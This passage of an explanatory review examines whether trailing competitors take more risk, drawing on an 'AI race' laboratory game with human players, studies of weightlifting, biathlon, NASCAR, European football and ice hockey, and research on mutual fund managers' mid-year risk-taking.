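The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Since a race lasted nine rounds on average, the prize mattered far more than the earnings along the way. The players could see each other's progress throughout.

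A player who chose Unsafe risked a setback, which would make them lose everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, and applied only to players who chose Unsafe in every round. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, for example, one Unsafe choice carried a 10% risk.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback. Choosing Unsafe therefore put a leader's likely prize at risk, but a trailing player who chose it and still lost faced no penalty. These rules gave trailing players a strong reason to choose Unsafe.

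When the maximum risk was high, both players were worse off if they both often chose Unsafe. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often at a 90% maximum risk than at 60%, but from the second round on, people chose it 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip bets, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

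The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that behaviour did not match their original model. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was significantly more often than in the other two versions in a simple comparison, but not once the analysis controlled for players' characteristics. The three versions also differed in more than maximum risk, because they ran on different dates and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players analysed in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

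### Did falling behind drive unsafe choices?

The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, rests on a different result, from an exploratory analysis done after the planned tests had failed. The analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onwards. Fernández Domingos and Han estimated how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with a player's lead or deficit, both players' previous choices and other characteristics.

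In one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, the coefficient for each extra step ahead was −0.296 (p = 0.048), so a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 43% chance one step ahead and a 57% chance one step behind. In the other version, which leaves out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient was −0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

The two figures apply only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The effect of position can vary with the previous round's choices, so in other cases it is the sum of several coefficients. A negative sum means that trailing players were more likely than leaders to choose Unsafe, and a positive sum means the opposite.

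| Previous round | Effect of each step ahead, leaving out first-round choice | Including first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.238 | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.210 | +0.170 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 |

After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect reverses. Most of the reversal comes from one interaction, estimated at +0.466 in the version with the significant position effect. Its p-value is 0.011, which makes it the stronger of the two results. Because people chose Unsafe more than half the time, the two rows with positive totals probably cover most of the decisions. A single position effect estimated across all situations is +0.106 without the first-round choice in the model and +0.065 with it. Neither is significant at the 5% level, but both are positive, which would mean leaders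 were slightly less safe.

Position is also hard to interpret because the researchers did not assign it. The gap between two players depends entirely on how often each has already chosen Unsafe. Players who are reckless from the start tend to move ahead, which makes leaders look less safe and could hide a real effect of falling behind. A player who is behind also has a rival who has chosen Unsafe more often, so what looks like a reaction to the deficit may be retaliation. Giving some players a random head start would help separate these explanations.

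The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than being behind did. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the coefficient on a rival's Unsafe choice was about 0.6 in both of the fullest versions of the model, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. Falling two steps behind would have a similar effect by the more favourable estimate above, but it takes four rounds of choosing Safe against an Unsafe rival to fall that far.

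Even this result depends on the method. The type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance gives each pair its own typical level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the coefficient is 0.28 (p = 0.057) for the rival's last move and −0.29 (p = 0.064) for position after two Safe choices, so neither is significant at the 5% level. Players were also significantly less likely to choose Unsafe if they had just done so, which the main analysis does not show.

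The data therefore give weak support to a narrower claim than the title's. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were behind may have been somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe. There is stronger evidence that players responded to their rivals' choices, and copying a rival could make both players less safe even when neither is behind. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next.

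### From players to firms

Experiments can show that an incentive is enough to change what some people do. The Wuhan students had no struggling business to save, and took more risk because the prizes had changed. An experiment that randomly assigns the lead can show the same for being ahead or behind, and the results from Nieken and Sliwka favour the theory. If trailing firms also take more risks, these results make it more plausible that their position is part of the reason.

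A 20-minute task with a £2 prize is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a firm, where a decision could cost billions. In addition, managers, engineers and boards make a company's decisions, and their own rewards may not depend on winning the race. Fernández Domingos and Han note that real races involve many competitors, uncertain capabilities, regulation and concern for reputation, all missing from their game.

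Students may also respond differently from people who compete for a living. According to Embrey and colleagues, a 2018 study by Kirchler and colleagues found that financial professionals took more risk when they were ranked against others, even if their pay did not depend on rank, while students did so only if their pay depended on it. Experiments on students may therefore underestimate the effect for people who care about rank for its own sake.

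The simulated AI race also could not test for the discouragement effect, because players paid nothing to continue and had no reason to quit. It could not test whether trailing players would endanger other people either, because players risked only their own earnings.

Evidence on that question has to come from outside the laboratory. In another part of the same thesis, Ostler examined American liver transplants. Until 2002, patients in intensive care had priority for donor livers, so a hospital could move its patients up the queue by placing them there unnecessarily, at the expense of sicker patients elsewhere. A new rule then based priority on clinical measures of illness. In data on about 93,000 patients, the share in intensive care before their transplant fell by 5 to 7 percentage points more at newer or much smaller transplant centres than at established ones. This suggests that centres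 that were further behind had placed patients in intensive care unnecessarily more often, though newer and smaller centres also differ from established ones in ways other than market position.

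## Sport: who takes risks, those behind or those being chased

Professional athletes compete for far more than the £2 prize in the AI-race experiment, and researchers know their ranks and prizes. In some sports, researchers can also see how much risk an athlete chose, separately from the result. But leads aren't assigned at random, so the best studies compare the same athlete at different points in one competition.

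In sports with large fields, unlike in two-player contests, most competitors have one rival just above them and another just below, so they are behind and being chased at the same time.

### Weightlifters and the medal places

An Olympic weightlifter gets three attempts at each of two lifts, and the heaviest successful attempt at each counts towards the total. A heavier bar brings a larger gain if the lift succeeds but is more likely to result in a failed lift, so Genakos and Pagliero used the announced weight to measure risk. They studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. A lifter's best and worst interim ranks during a competition differed by 6.4 places on average, which allowed the researchers to compare each lifter's choices at different ranks.

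The weights lifters announced rose from first place to sixth and then fell. Below 17th place, lifters took no more risk than they did in first. Within the same competition, a lifter attempted about 0.9 kg more when in sixth place than when in first. After Genakos and Pagliero corrected for the effect of earlier luck on rank, the difference was at least 1.8 kg, or half the average increase from one attempt to the next.

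The largest differences in attempted weight between neighbouring ranks occurred where the prize changed. Lifters in second place attempted 0.40 kg more than in first, and lifters in fourth, just outside the medals, attempted 0.24 kg more than in third. Lifters further down had less to gain from taking a risk. A successful lift from tenth place moved a lifter up only 1.6 places on average, still far from a medal.

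Lifters far down the ranking do not seem to have stopped trying, although the fall in risk resembles the discouragement effect. At any given weight, their chance of success kept rising as their rank got worse. A lifter was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero suspect that leaders perform worse under pressure, partly because success rates were also about 13 percentage points lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships.

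Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so attempting 1.8 kg more lowered a sixth-placed lifter's chance by only about 2 points. The same lifter therefore took more risk in sixth place than in first and still failed less often. Judging risk by the number of failed lifts would wrongly suggest that the leaders took the most risk. This is a problem for studies that have to infer risk from results such as crashes or goals.

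### Rivals above and rivals below

Genakos and Pagliero also checked how close each lifter was to the next rival ahead and behind. Compared with lifters who had close rivals on both sides, those with a close rival ahead and a distant one behind attempted 1.2 kg more, while those with a close rival behind and a distant one ahead attempted 1.2 kg less. This fits the theory, since a lifter with a place to lose and little chance of gaining one should play safe. But both situations were rare, together making up about 9% of the observations.

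*Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) examined the same question in amateur bench-press competitions, using 246,521 observations from a public archive. Each lifter has three attempts and must declare the next weight within about a minute of the previous attempt. The study measured pressure from below as the weight declared by the rival ranked one place lower, minus the lifter's own best so far. It measured pressure from above the same way for the rival one place higher, but used a predicted weight because that rival had usually not declared yet.

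For each extra kilogram of pressure from a rival above them, lifters added 0.45 kg to their second attempt and 0.41 kg to their third. For each extra kilogram of pressure from a rival below, they added only 0.11 kg and 0.06 kg. Men responded more strongly than women to a rival above, and experienced lifters responded more strongly than less experienced ones.

Nishihata and Otani expected lifters to care more about losing a place than about gaining one. The weights lifters chose suggest the opposite, but their success rates fit the expectation better. On the third attempt, lifters were 3.3 percentage points more likely to succeed if a lower-ranked rival had already lifted more than their best, and 3.8 points less likely if the attempt would take them past the rival above. Both measures of pressure are flawed because they depend partly on the lifter's own best so far, so a poor start increases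 the pressure even if the rivals do nothing unusual.

A failed lift costs a lifter an attempt, but does not reduce a score already achieved. In biathlon, which combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting, a risk can make the athlete's position worse. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, were interested in actions that bring an immediate gain and a chance of a large loss. One of their examples is a hospital manager who pushes patients towards unnecessary treatment to improve the hospital's finances, at the risk of a lawsuit. In their model,

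performance = starting position + speed + mistakes

where the last term is zero or negative. Working faster makes mistakes more costly on average, by exactly enough to cancel the gain in speed. Extra speed therefore widens the spread of results without changing the average. As in the lopsided gamble in the ten-point example, the usual result is a little better and the occasional bad one much worse.

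In the model's equilibrium, trailing competitors always work faster than their natural pace, while leaders may work faster or slower than theirs. Trailing competitors speed up further as the gap narrows, and leaders also speed up if the gap is small enough. Adding more rivals has a similar effect. Competitors take the most risk in a close race, because a cautious competitor has almost no chance of winning it.

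Gürtler and colleagues tested this on 130 World Cup races between 2016 and 2022. Biathletes in these races ski five laps and stop four times to shoot at five targets, and each miss adds a 150-metre penalty loop. Skiing hard just before shooting saves time but makes it harder to aim, so the researchers measured risk by speed on the last stretch before the final shooting. Skiing one standard deviation faster was associated with 6% more misses. In the men's mass-start race at the 2017 World Championships, that would have meant saving about 2.9 seconds and raising the average number of misses from 0.63 to 0.67.

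A penalty loop takes more than 20 seconds, so the extra misses would add about a second on average. That is less than the time saved, so on these figures skiing harder is faster on average, like skipping a safety step. The true time lost may be greater, because hard skiing could slow the athlete on the last lap. Athletes having a good day may also both ski faster and shoot better, which would hide some of the misses that hard skiing causes.

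Athletes with one rival less than five seconds ahead skied 0.20 standard deviations faster than those with none. With one rival less than five seconds behind, the difference was only 0.05. Even the larger effect adds only about one miss in every 130 visits to the shooting range. Some of the extra speed might come from slipstreaming, the reduced air resistance behind another skier. Gürtler and colleagues think this unlikely because the effect was stronger on the fourth lap than on the third. Slipstreaming could still explain part of why a rival ahead has more effect than one behind, because a skier gets most of the shelter from someone in front.

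Evidence from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, suggests instead that drivers take more risks when rivals are close behind them. In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) modelled drivers' chances of crashing in a race, using data from NASCAR's top competition from 1990 to 2003. Drivers crashed more often when more lower-ranked rivals were close enough to take their place in the standings. Rivals just above them had a smaller effect. The effect of lower-ranked rivals was strongest when the standings changed little from race to race. Bothner and colleagues suggest that stable rankings focus drivers' attention on their nearest competitors.

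| Sport | Measure of risk | Close rival ahead | Close rival behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weightlifting | Weight attempted | 1.2 kg more | 1.2 kg less |
| Bench press | Weight of second attempt, per kilogram of pressure | 0.45 kg more | 0.11 kg more |
| Biathlon | Speed before the final shooting, in standard deviations | 0.20 faster | 0.05 faster |
| NASCAR | Chance of a crash | Smaller effect | Larger effect |

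In the three sports where researchers could measure something close to the athlete's own choice, athletes took more risk with a close rival ahead than with a close rival behind. The NASCAR result may differ because crashes, like failed lifts, depend on how well athletes perform as well as how much risk they choose. Drivers who feel threatened may drive worse, or a rival trying to pass may cause the crash.

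Another possible reason is that the ways to defend a place differ between sports. A weightlifter keeps every successful lift, so a moderate attempt can be a good defence, and a biathlete can hold off a rival by shooting accurately. But a racing driver who slows down gets overtaken. If caution loses the place, the competitor being chased may have as much reason to take risks as the chaser.

### Prize money and accidents

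Racing drivers can injure other people, so their accidents are more relevant to safety than a failed lift or a missed target. In *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, Becker and Huselid (1992) asked whether larger differences in prize money led to more dangerous driving. They studied 28 of the 29 NASCAR races in 1990 and measured the prize spread as the gap between the average prize for the top 20 finishers and the average for everyone else. They measured danger by the number of caution laps, which drivers complete at reduced speed and without overtaking while crews clear the track.

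Becker and Huselid found almost no relationship between the prize spread and caution laps across all 28 races. A pattern appeared only when they separated out the races with spreads more than one standard deviation above the average. In those races, each additional $1,000 of spread went with about 4.5 more caution laps, an increase of more than 10%. In the other races, a larger spread went with fewer caution laps, which suggests more careful driving.

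The increase at high spreads is weak evidence. Only three of the 28 races had spreads well above the usual range of $8,000 to $13,000, so the estimate depends on three races at most. It is significant only at the 10% level. Becker and Huselid left out the Daytona season opener, which had the largest prizes, and the estimate shrinks considerably if that race is included. They advise reading it very cautiously. Their finding that drivers perform better when the prize spread is larger has more support. *Prize Structure and Performance*, which covers 1,114 NASCAR races between 1975 and 2009, also reports results in line with tournament theory.

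Even if large prizes cause accidents, trailing drivers may not be responsible. In *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, O'Roark, Wood and Demblowski (2012) studied the play-off that decides the NASCAR championship. Accidents increased once the play-off began, both for drivers close to the leaders and for those far behind. The researchers note that this contradicts tournament theory, which predicts that position should matter.

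In Formula One, risk-taking seems to depend more on how close two drivers are in standing than on which one is behind. According to the management scholar Henrich Greve, a 2018 study by Piezunka and colleagues found that drivers of similar age collided especially often when they also had similar status, and when they were high in the rankings near the end of the season. Two drivers of nearly equal standing threaten each other's position, so a collision between them does not show which one took the risk.

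### Football ties over two games

In the knockout rounds of European club football, two teams play each other twice, once at each team's ground, and the team with more goals in total advances. A team that lost the first game has a strong reason to take risks in the second. In the later rounds, a random draw decides which team plays at home first, and that team is usually more likely to take a lead. The home side won 53% of first games and lost 21%.

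Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, examined 573 of these ties, played between 1955 and 2009. If trailing teams gambled, second games should have had fewer draws and more goals than first games. The shares of home wins, draws and away wins were almost the same in both games. The average number of goals rose from 2.48 to 2.70, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031), but the full distributions of goals did not differ significantly.

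Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach call this increase of about one goal in every five games negligible, but it is a 9% rise, larger than some of the effects in other sports. The size of the first-game lead had no detectable relationship with the number of goals in the second game. This is a stronger point against the theory, because if larger deficits led to riskier play, bigger first-game leads should have been followed by more goals.

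The researchers also found no sign that an early lead helped a team by encouraging it or discouraging its opponent. Teams playing the second game at home won 51.8% of ties, not significantly different from half. The published version, *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* (2017), also considers whether leaders sabotage their rivals. The data supported none of the three expected effects.

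One explanation they offer comes from Nieken and Sliwka's model, in which a leader copies a trailing player's gamble when their results are closely correlated. In football, a team that sends defenders forward makes goals more likely at both ends. The team that plays at home first may expect its opponent to gamble later and so take more risk in the first game, leaving no difference between the two teams. Another explanation they offer is that incentives within a team may weaken the effect of competition between teams, which could explain why studies of individual athletes more often find that position matters.

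Goals are also an imprecise measure of risk-taking, because the total may hardly change if the trailing team attacks more while the leader defends more. Substitutions are a more direct measure. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach cite a 2005 study of the German league by Grund and Gürtler, which found that coaches of losing teams replaced defensive players with attacking ones, but that this did not help. The football evidence is therefore stronger against a large effect on results than against the idea that trailing teams try to take more risks.

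### When to pull the goalkeeper

A losing ice hockey team can take an unusually clear gamble near the end of a game by replacing its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which leaves its net empty. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) used scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season to calculate when a team should do this.

With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. If one team pulls its goalkeeper, its own chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%, so on average it concedes more goals than it scores. But for a team one goal down with a minute left, pulling the goalkeeper raises the chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out from 3.8% to 10.1%. The opponent's chance rises from 3.8% to 22.1%, but this matters little because a team gets the same league points whether it loses by one goal or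 two.

Asness and Brown divided the game into ten-second steps and worked backwards from the end. At each step they compared the league points a team could expect from pulling the goalkeeper immediately with those it could expect from waiting, assuming the best choices from then on. In a 60-minute NHL game, they recommend pulling the goalkeeper much earlier than most fans would expect.

| Goals behind | Time left when the team should pull its goalkeeper |
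|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes 10 seconds |
| 2 | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 23 minutes 40 seconds |
| 4 or more | Any time |

If a team that has pulled its goalkeeper scores but still trails, it should send the goalkeeper back until the recommended time to pull at the new deficit. Following these rules, rather than never pulling the goalkeeper, would be worth about 0.05 points per game, or about four points over a season. In 2015–16, two teams that missed the play-offs would have qualified with four more points.

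In practice, coaches who are behind do gamble, as the theory predicts, but they wait much longer than they should according to the calculation. NHL teams pull their goalkeepers with less than two minutes left, and often with only one, according to a New York University notice about the study published by Newswise.

The exact times depend on simplifying assumptions. The model treats the teams as equally good and ignores where the puck is, which later work such as Chance's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play* takes into account. The scoring rates with an empty net come from only 2,206 minutes of play, presumably most of it near the end of games, and opponents might adapt if teams played this way for longer. Still, the conclusion that coaches wait too long holds even if the estimates change a lot. If the extra attacker raised a team's chance of scoring to only 1.48%,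 a team one goal down should still pull its goalie about four minutes from the end. Waiting until the last minute would be right only if the chance of scoring with the extra attacker were about 60% lower than estimated.

According to Benefits Canada's *Pulling the Goalie and Investment Decisions*, Asness and Brown think coaches and investment managers both worry about their reputations and want to look prudent, especially when they lose. They do not think coaches misunderstand the game. A coach who pulls the goalkeeper early and loses by three goals may get the blame, while one who waits and loses by one has done what everyone expects. The larger defeat is no worse for the team in the standings, but it may get the coach fired.

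## Mutual fund managers at mid-year

Like a hockey coach, a mutual fund manager may be fired if a gamble fails. Fund managers can also earn a large bonus for finishing the year near the top. A manager who is behind in July therefore has a reason to take more risk, to win the bonus, and a reason to take less, to keep the job. Researchers can test which reason is stronger using decades of data on funds' returns and holdings.

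### How funds compete on rank

A mutual fund pools money from many investors to buy shares or bonds. The company that runs the fund hires a portfolio manager to choose the investments and charges a yearly fee, usually a fixed percentage of the fund's assets. The fee doesn't depend directly on the fund's rank, but investors put new money into the funds that did best the year before and are slower to leave the worst, according to Ma, Tang and Wang's (2024) survey of the research, *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry*. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) found that new money enlarged the top 5% of American share funds by nearly 12% over the following year, and that inflows rose most steeply within the top 20%.

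If a fund gains more fees by rising from the middle to the top than it loses by falling to the bottom, a gamble on rank pays on average. However, *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, by Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, reports that a 2013 study by Spiegel and Zhang found that flows of investors' money rise in a straight line with performance when properly measured, which would remove the advantage.

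Even so, managers' own pay can depend on rank. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, a strategy+business article by the finance researchers Keith Brown and Laura Starks, gives an example of a typical scheme. A manager whose fund ranks in the top quarter of similar funds earns a bonus equal to a full year's base salary, one in the next quarter earns half that, and one below the median earns no bonus. A manager who finishes last therefore earns the same as one who finishes just below the median, as long as they keep the job.

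### The 1996 study

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether managers respond to these incentives. They studied 334 growth-oriented funds, which mainly seek rising share prices rather than income, and treated each year from 1980 to 1991 as a separate tournament. In their main comparison, they called a fund a mid-year winner if its return from January to July was above the median and a loser if it was below. They then calculated

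risk adjustment ratio = (standard deviation of monthly returns after July) / (standard deviation of monthly returns up to July)

A fund whose monthly returns had a standard deviation of 4% up to July and 5% afterwards would have a ratio of 1.25. Because the whole market's volatility can change during a year, the researchers compared each fund's ratio with the median ratio rather than with 1. This sorted the funds into four groups: winners and losers with high ratios, and winners and losers with low ones. If interim rank made no difference, each group would contain about 25% of the funds.

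Losers were more likely than winners to have high ratios. This pattern was absent from 1980 to 1985 but clear from 1986 to 1991. Brown and colleagues linked the change to the industry's growth and to investors' increasing attention to performance.

The method counts how many funds changed their risk, but not by how much. A later study, Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, gives some idea of the size of the effect. In its data for 1986 to 1991, which cover more types of fund and measure risk differently, about 56% of losers had above-median ratios, compared with 44% of winners. Losers were therefore more likely to increase their risk relative to other funds, but many did not, and many winners did.

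Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how new money had responded to funds' performance between 1982 and 1992. From this they worked out which funds would gain from more risk and which from less, given their returns so far that year. They then compared the shares each fund held in September and December, and found that funds had changed their risk in the direction these incentives favoured. Later researchers disagree about which side this supports. Ma and colleagues group it with the 1996 study, while Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, cite it as evidence that winners had the greater incentive to take risks.

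### Disputes over measurement

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns, and the effect disappeared. Daily returns give a much more precise estimate of volatility. If returns follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from the five monthly returns from August to December has a typical error of about 35%, compared with about 7% for the roughly 105 daily returns in the same months.

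Imprecision alone should not make losers look riskier than winners. Busse traced the difference to autocorrelation, which here means the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's. A monthly return is roughly the sum of 21 daily returns. If these are unrelated, good and bad days partly cancel out. If good days tend to follow good days, they cancel out less, and the monthly figure varies more even though no single day is any riskier. When only neighbouring days are correlated, by an amount ρ,

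monthly variance ≈ 21 × daily variance × (1 + 2ρ × 20/21)

If ρ rises from 0 to 0.1 between the two parts of the year, the monthly standard deviation rises by about 9% while the daily one stays the same. If ρ changes differently for losers and winners, monthly data can show a tournament effect where none exists. This could happen, for example, if one group holds more rarely traded shares, whose prices take a day or two to reflect news.

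Jans and Otten report that Goriaev, Nijman and Werker reached the opposite conclusion to Busse, finding that autocorrelation distorts tests on daily returns more than tests on monthly ones. A 2012 study by Schwarz identified a different problem, which Ma and colleagues call sorting bias. Funds that take unusually high risk in the first half of a year tend to return to normal in the second. If those funds are mostly winners at mid-year, as they may be in a rising market, the winners will appear to be protecting their lead. After correcting for this bias, Schwarz still found that losers increased their risk.

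Results from other kinds of fund are also mixed. In *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Melton, Zorn and DeFusco applied the 1996 method to American funds that invested globally or abroad between 1989 and 1997. They found little evidence that funds behind at mid-year raised their risk more than the leaders did. Among international growth funds, the few significant differences were in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that investors buy such funds to spread their risk and care less about rankings, which would reduce the reward for finishing first.

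### Leaders who protect a lead

A test that compares only losers with winners cannot show which group changed, so the 1996 result could mean that losers took more risk, that winners took less, or both. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each group with the funds in the middle. They used daily returns from 1999 to 2022 and ranked funds within 12 investment styles, which gave 288 yearly tournaments. The table shows how annualised volatility, the standard deviation of returns scaled to a full year, changed between the first and second halves of a typical year.

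| Rank at the end of June | Change in volatility, percentage points | Relative to the middle group |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | −2.402 | −0.421 |
| Middle 60% | −1.981 | |
| Bottom 20% | −2.318 | −0.337 |

The trailing funds cut their risk relative to the middle group, which contradicts the simple rule that competitors who are behind take more risk. The leaders cut theirs slightly more, so comparing only the top and bottom groups would suggest a weak version of the 1996 pattern, even though neither group increased its risk. All of these differences are small compared with the average fund's volatility of 20%.

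Chen and colleagues expected leaders, rather than trailing funds, to change how much risk they take. In their model, more than two equally able funds compete for one prize, and all of them start by taking as much risk as possible. Later, a leader with a large enough lead "locks in" by taking no risk, while the trailing funds keep taking as much as they can. Suppose a leader faces two rivals who are tied with each other, and each rival's result over the rest of the year has a standard deviation of 10 points. With a 3-point lead, the leader wins 38% of the time by taking no risk and 42% by taking the same risk as the rivals. Taking no risk is worse here because either rival could get lucky and overtake. With a 10-point lead, the leader wins 71% of the time by taking no risk and 63% by taking the same risk as the rivals.

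The leaders' behaviour fits this model well. Almost all of their reduction in volatility came from the top 5% of funds, which cut it by 1.90 points relative to the middle group, while funds between the 80th and 90th percentiles increased it by 0.10. Leaders also cut more as the deadline approached. By December, the top 20% cut volatility by 0.821 points relative to the middle group, about twice the July figure.

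The model does not explain why trailing funds became more cautious. Chen and colleagues suggest that their managers feared dismissal. Sorting bias might also contribute, since funds at either extreme at mid-year have usually had a volatile first half and would then look calmer in the second. Chen and colleagues doubt that this explains their findings, because the size of the gap mattered more for leaders than for trailing funds. This argument is a good defence of the result for leaders, but it does not show how much of the smaller reduction in risk by trailing funds was deliberate.

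### Why a leader might gamble

In some data, including Busse's, mid-year winners seem to raise their risk more than losers do. Taylor (2003) explained this with a game between two managers who each choose a risky or a safe investment. Hallahan and Faff, in *Tournament Behavior in Australian Superannuation Funds*, summarise Taylor's prediction that the loser gambles if managers compete against a fixed benchmark, but the winner gambles if they compete against an active rival.

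As in Cabral's research race, the leader wants to make the same choice as the trailing manager, who wants to choose differently. In a simple version of the game, suppose that the leader is 5 points ahead and that shares will beat the safe investment by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If only the trailing manager buys shares, that manager overtakes 42% of the time. If only the leader buys them, shares do badly enough for the trailing manager to overtake 21% of the time. The leader is therefore more likely to lose the lead by missing a rise in share prices than by being the only one to suffer a fall. In equilibrium, the leader buys shares 67% of the time and the trailing manager 33%.

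This explanation requires each manager to watch a particular rival, which is hard when hundreds are competing. It may apply better to competition within a company. Ma and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Kempf and Ruenzi, which found that losers raised their risk more than winners in companies with many funds, while winners raised theirs more in companies with few.

Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, predict that winners will take more risk even when they have very many competitors. In their basic model, the new money a fund attracts rises ever more steeply with its return relative to the industry average, so every manager, ahead or behind, wants that relative return to vary as much as possible. Managers can divide their fund's money between a risky share and a riskless bond with the same average return, but cannot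 borrow to buy more of either.

Suppose that the average fund holds $50 of the share for every $100 it had at the start of the year. A winning fund that has grown to $110 can hold $60 more of the share than average by putting everything into it, or $50 less by buying only the bond. A losing fund that has shrunk to $90 can hold only $40 more than average, or $50 less. To be as different as possible, the winner buys the share and the loser buys the bond. In general, a manager buys the share when

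value of the fund ≥ 2 × average holding of the share

The losing fund is still gambling, since it will gain on the industry if the share falls. But its own returns don't vary, so a researcher who measures only volatility would call it cautious.

The prediction depends on managers being fairly tolerant of risk. In the same model, more cautious managers choose nearly the same portfolio whatever their interim rank. Chen and colleagues also found that managers with the largest leads still cut risk the most after the effects of general market movements were removed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders try to stand out.

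Jans and Otten found signs of both patterns in 422 British funds, using five months in turn as the mid-year point. Between 1989 and 1996, losers raised their risk significantly more than winners in four of the five tests. Between 1997 and 2003, winners raised theirs more in four of the five. Jans and Otten suggest that managers had learned of the 1996 study, so winners began to expect losers to gamble and responded as Taylor's model predicts. A simpler explanation is that share prices fell during much of the second period, and losing managers have different things to fear in a falling market.

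### Bonuses and the danger of dismissal

Kempf and colleagues argue that the chance of a bonus encourages a manager who is behind to gamble, but that a failed gamble could turn a poor year into one bad enough to get the manager fired. Mid-year winners are in little danger of being fired, so only the bonus matters to them, and it encourages them to protect their lead.

The balance should depend on the market. When share prices rise, investors put a lot of new money into funds, bonuses for the best managers are large, and companies launch new funds that need managers. After a fall, investors put in less new money, and companies close poorly performing funds and dismiss more managers, who then struggle to find another job. Kempf and colleagues predicted that losing managers would raise their risk more than winners in rising markets and less in falling ones.

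They tested this with 18,924 yearly observations of American share funds from 1980 to 2003, and classified each year by whether the market had risen or fallen by mid-year. A fund's volatility can change because its shares become more volatile, even if the manager does nothing. To isolate the manager's decision, they calculated how volatile each fund's second-half portfolio would have been in the first half of the year, and compared that with the volatility of the portfolio the fund actually held then.

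The table shows the share of funds whose risk, measured this way, changed more than that of the typical fund of the same type.

| Years | Mid-year losers | Mid-year winners |
|---|---|---|
| 17 years with a rising market | 55% | 45% |
| 7 years with a falling market | 41% | 58% |
| All 24 years | 50% | 49% |
| 1991 (market up 15.8% by mid-year) | 66% | 34% |
| 2002 (market down 12.1% by mid-year) | 33% | 67% |

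In falling markets, the best-ranked managers raised their intended risk by 1.6 percentage points more than the worst-ranked, or about a tenth of the average fund's risk. In rising markets, the worst-ranked raised theirs by 0.9 points more than the best-ranked. Both differences tended to be larger when the market rose or fell further. The results were significant in the predicted direction in 17 of the 24 years and in the opposite direction in one. The two patterns cancel out almost exactly over the whole period, so a researcher who pooled the years would conclude that interim rank made no difference.

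This may also explain why the 1996 study found an effect only in the later years it covered. The market was down at mid-year in two of the six years from 1980 to 1985, but in none from 1986 to 1991.

In falling markets, losing managers became more cautious than winners, which suggests that they had a reason to avoid risk. If a bad market only made bonuses smaller, they would have had less reason to gamble and should have behaved more like winners. Fear of losing their jobs is a plausible reason for their caution, though Kempf and colleagues inferred that fear from the state of the market and did not measure each manager's chance of dismissal.

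Sorting bias is a serious rival explanation because it predicts the same reversal. High-risk funds tend to lead when the market rises and trail when it falls. If their risk then returns to normal, winners will appear to cut risk in rising markets, and losers will appear to cut it in falling markets. Kempf and colleagues found that funds with a risky first half did reduce their risk afterwards. But when they controlled for first-half risk and other fund characteristics, the difference between winners and losers shrank only slightly in both kinds of market and remained significant.

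Their test of managers' experience gives less support. They expected that managers with long careers might worry less about dismissal, since they have established reputations and are closer to retirement. In rising markets, managers with above-average experience responded only about half as strongly to their interim rank. In falling markets, experience made no detectable difference, so the expected link between job security and risk-taking did not appear there. Kempf and colleagues conclude that even older managers care about keeping their jobs.

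Other research does find that link. Chevalier and Ellison (1998), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, show that the way companies dismiss managers can give younger ones a reason to avoid risk. Younger managers took less of the risk that comes from choosing particular shares, and their portfolios differed less from those of other funds. Holding a portfolio similar to other funds' makes it harder for a manager who is behind to catch up, but it also reduces the chance of a conspicuous failure.

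### Contracts, personal stakes and desperate managers

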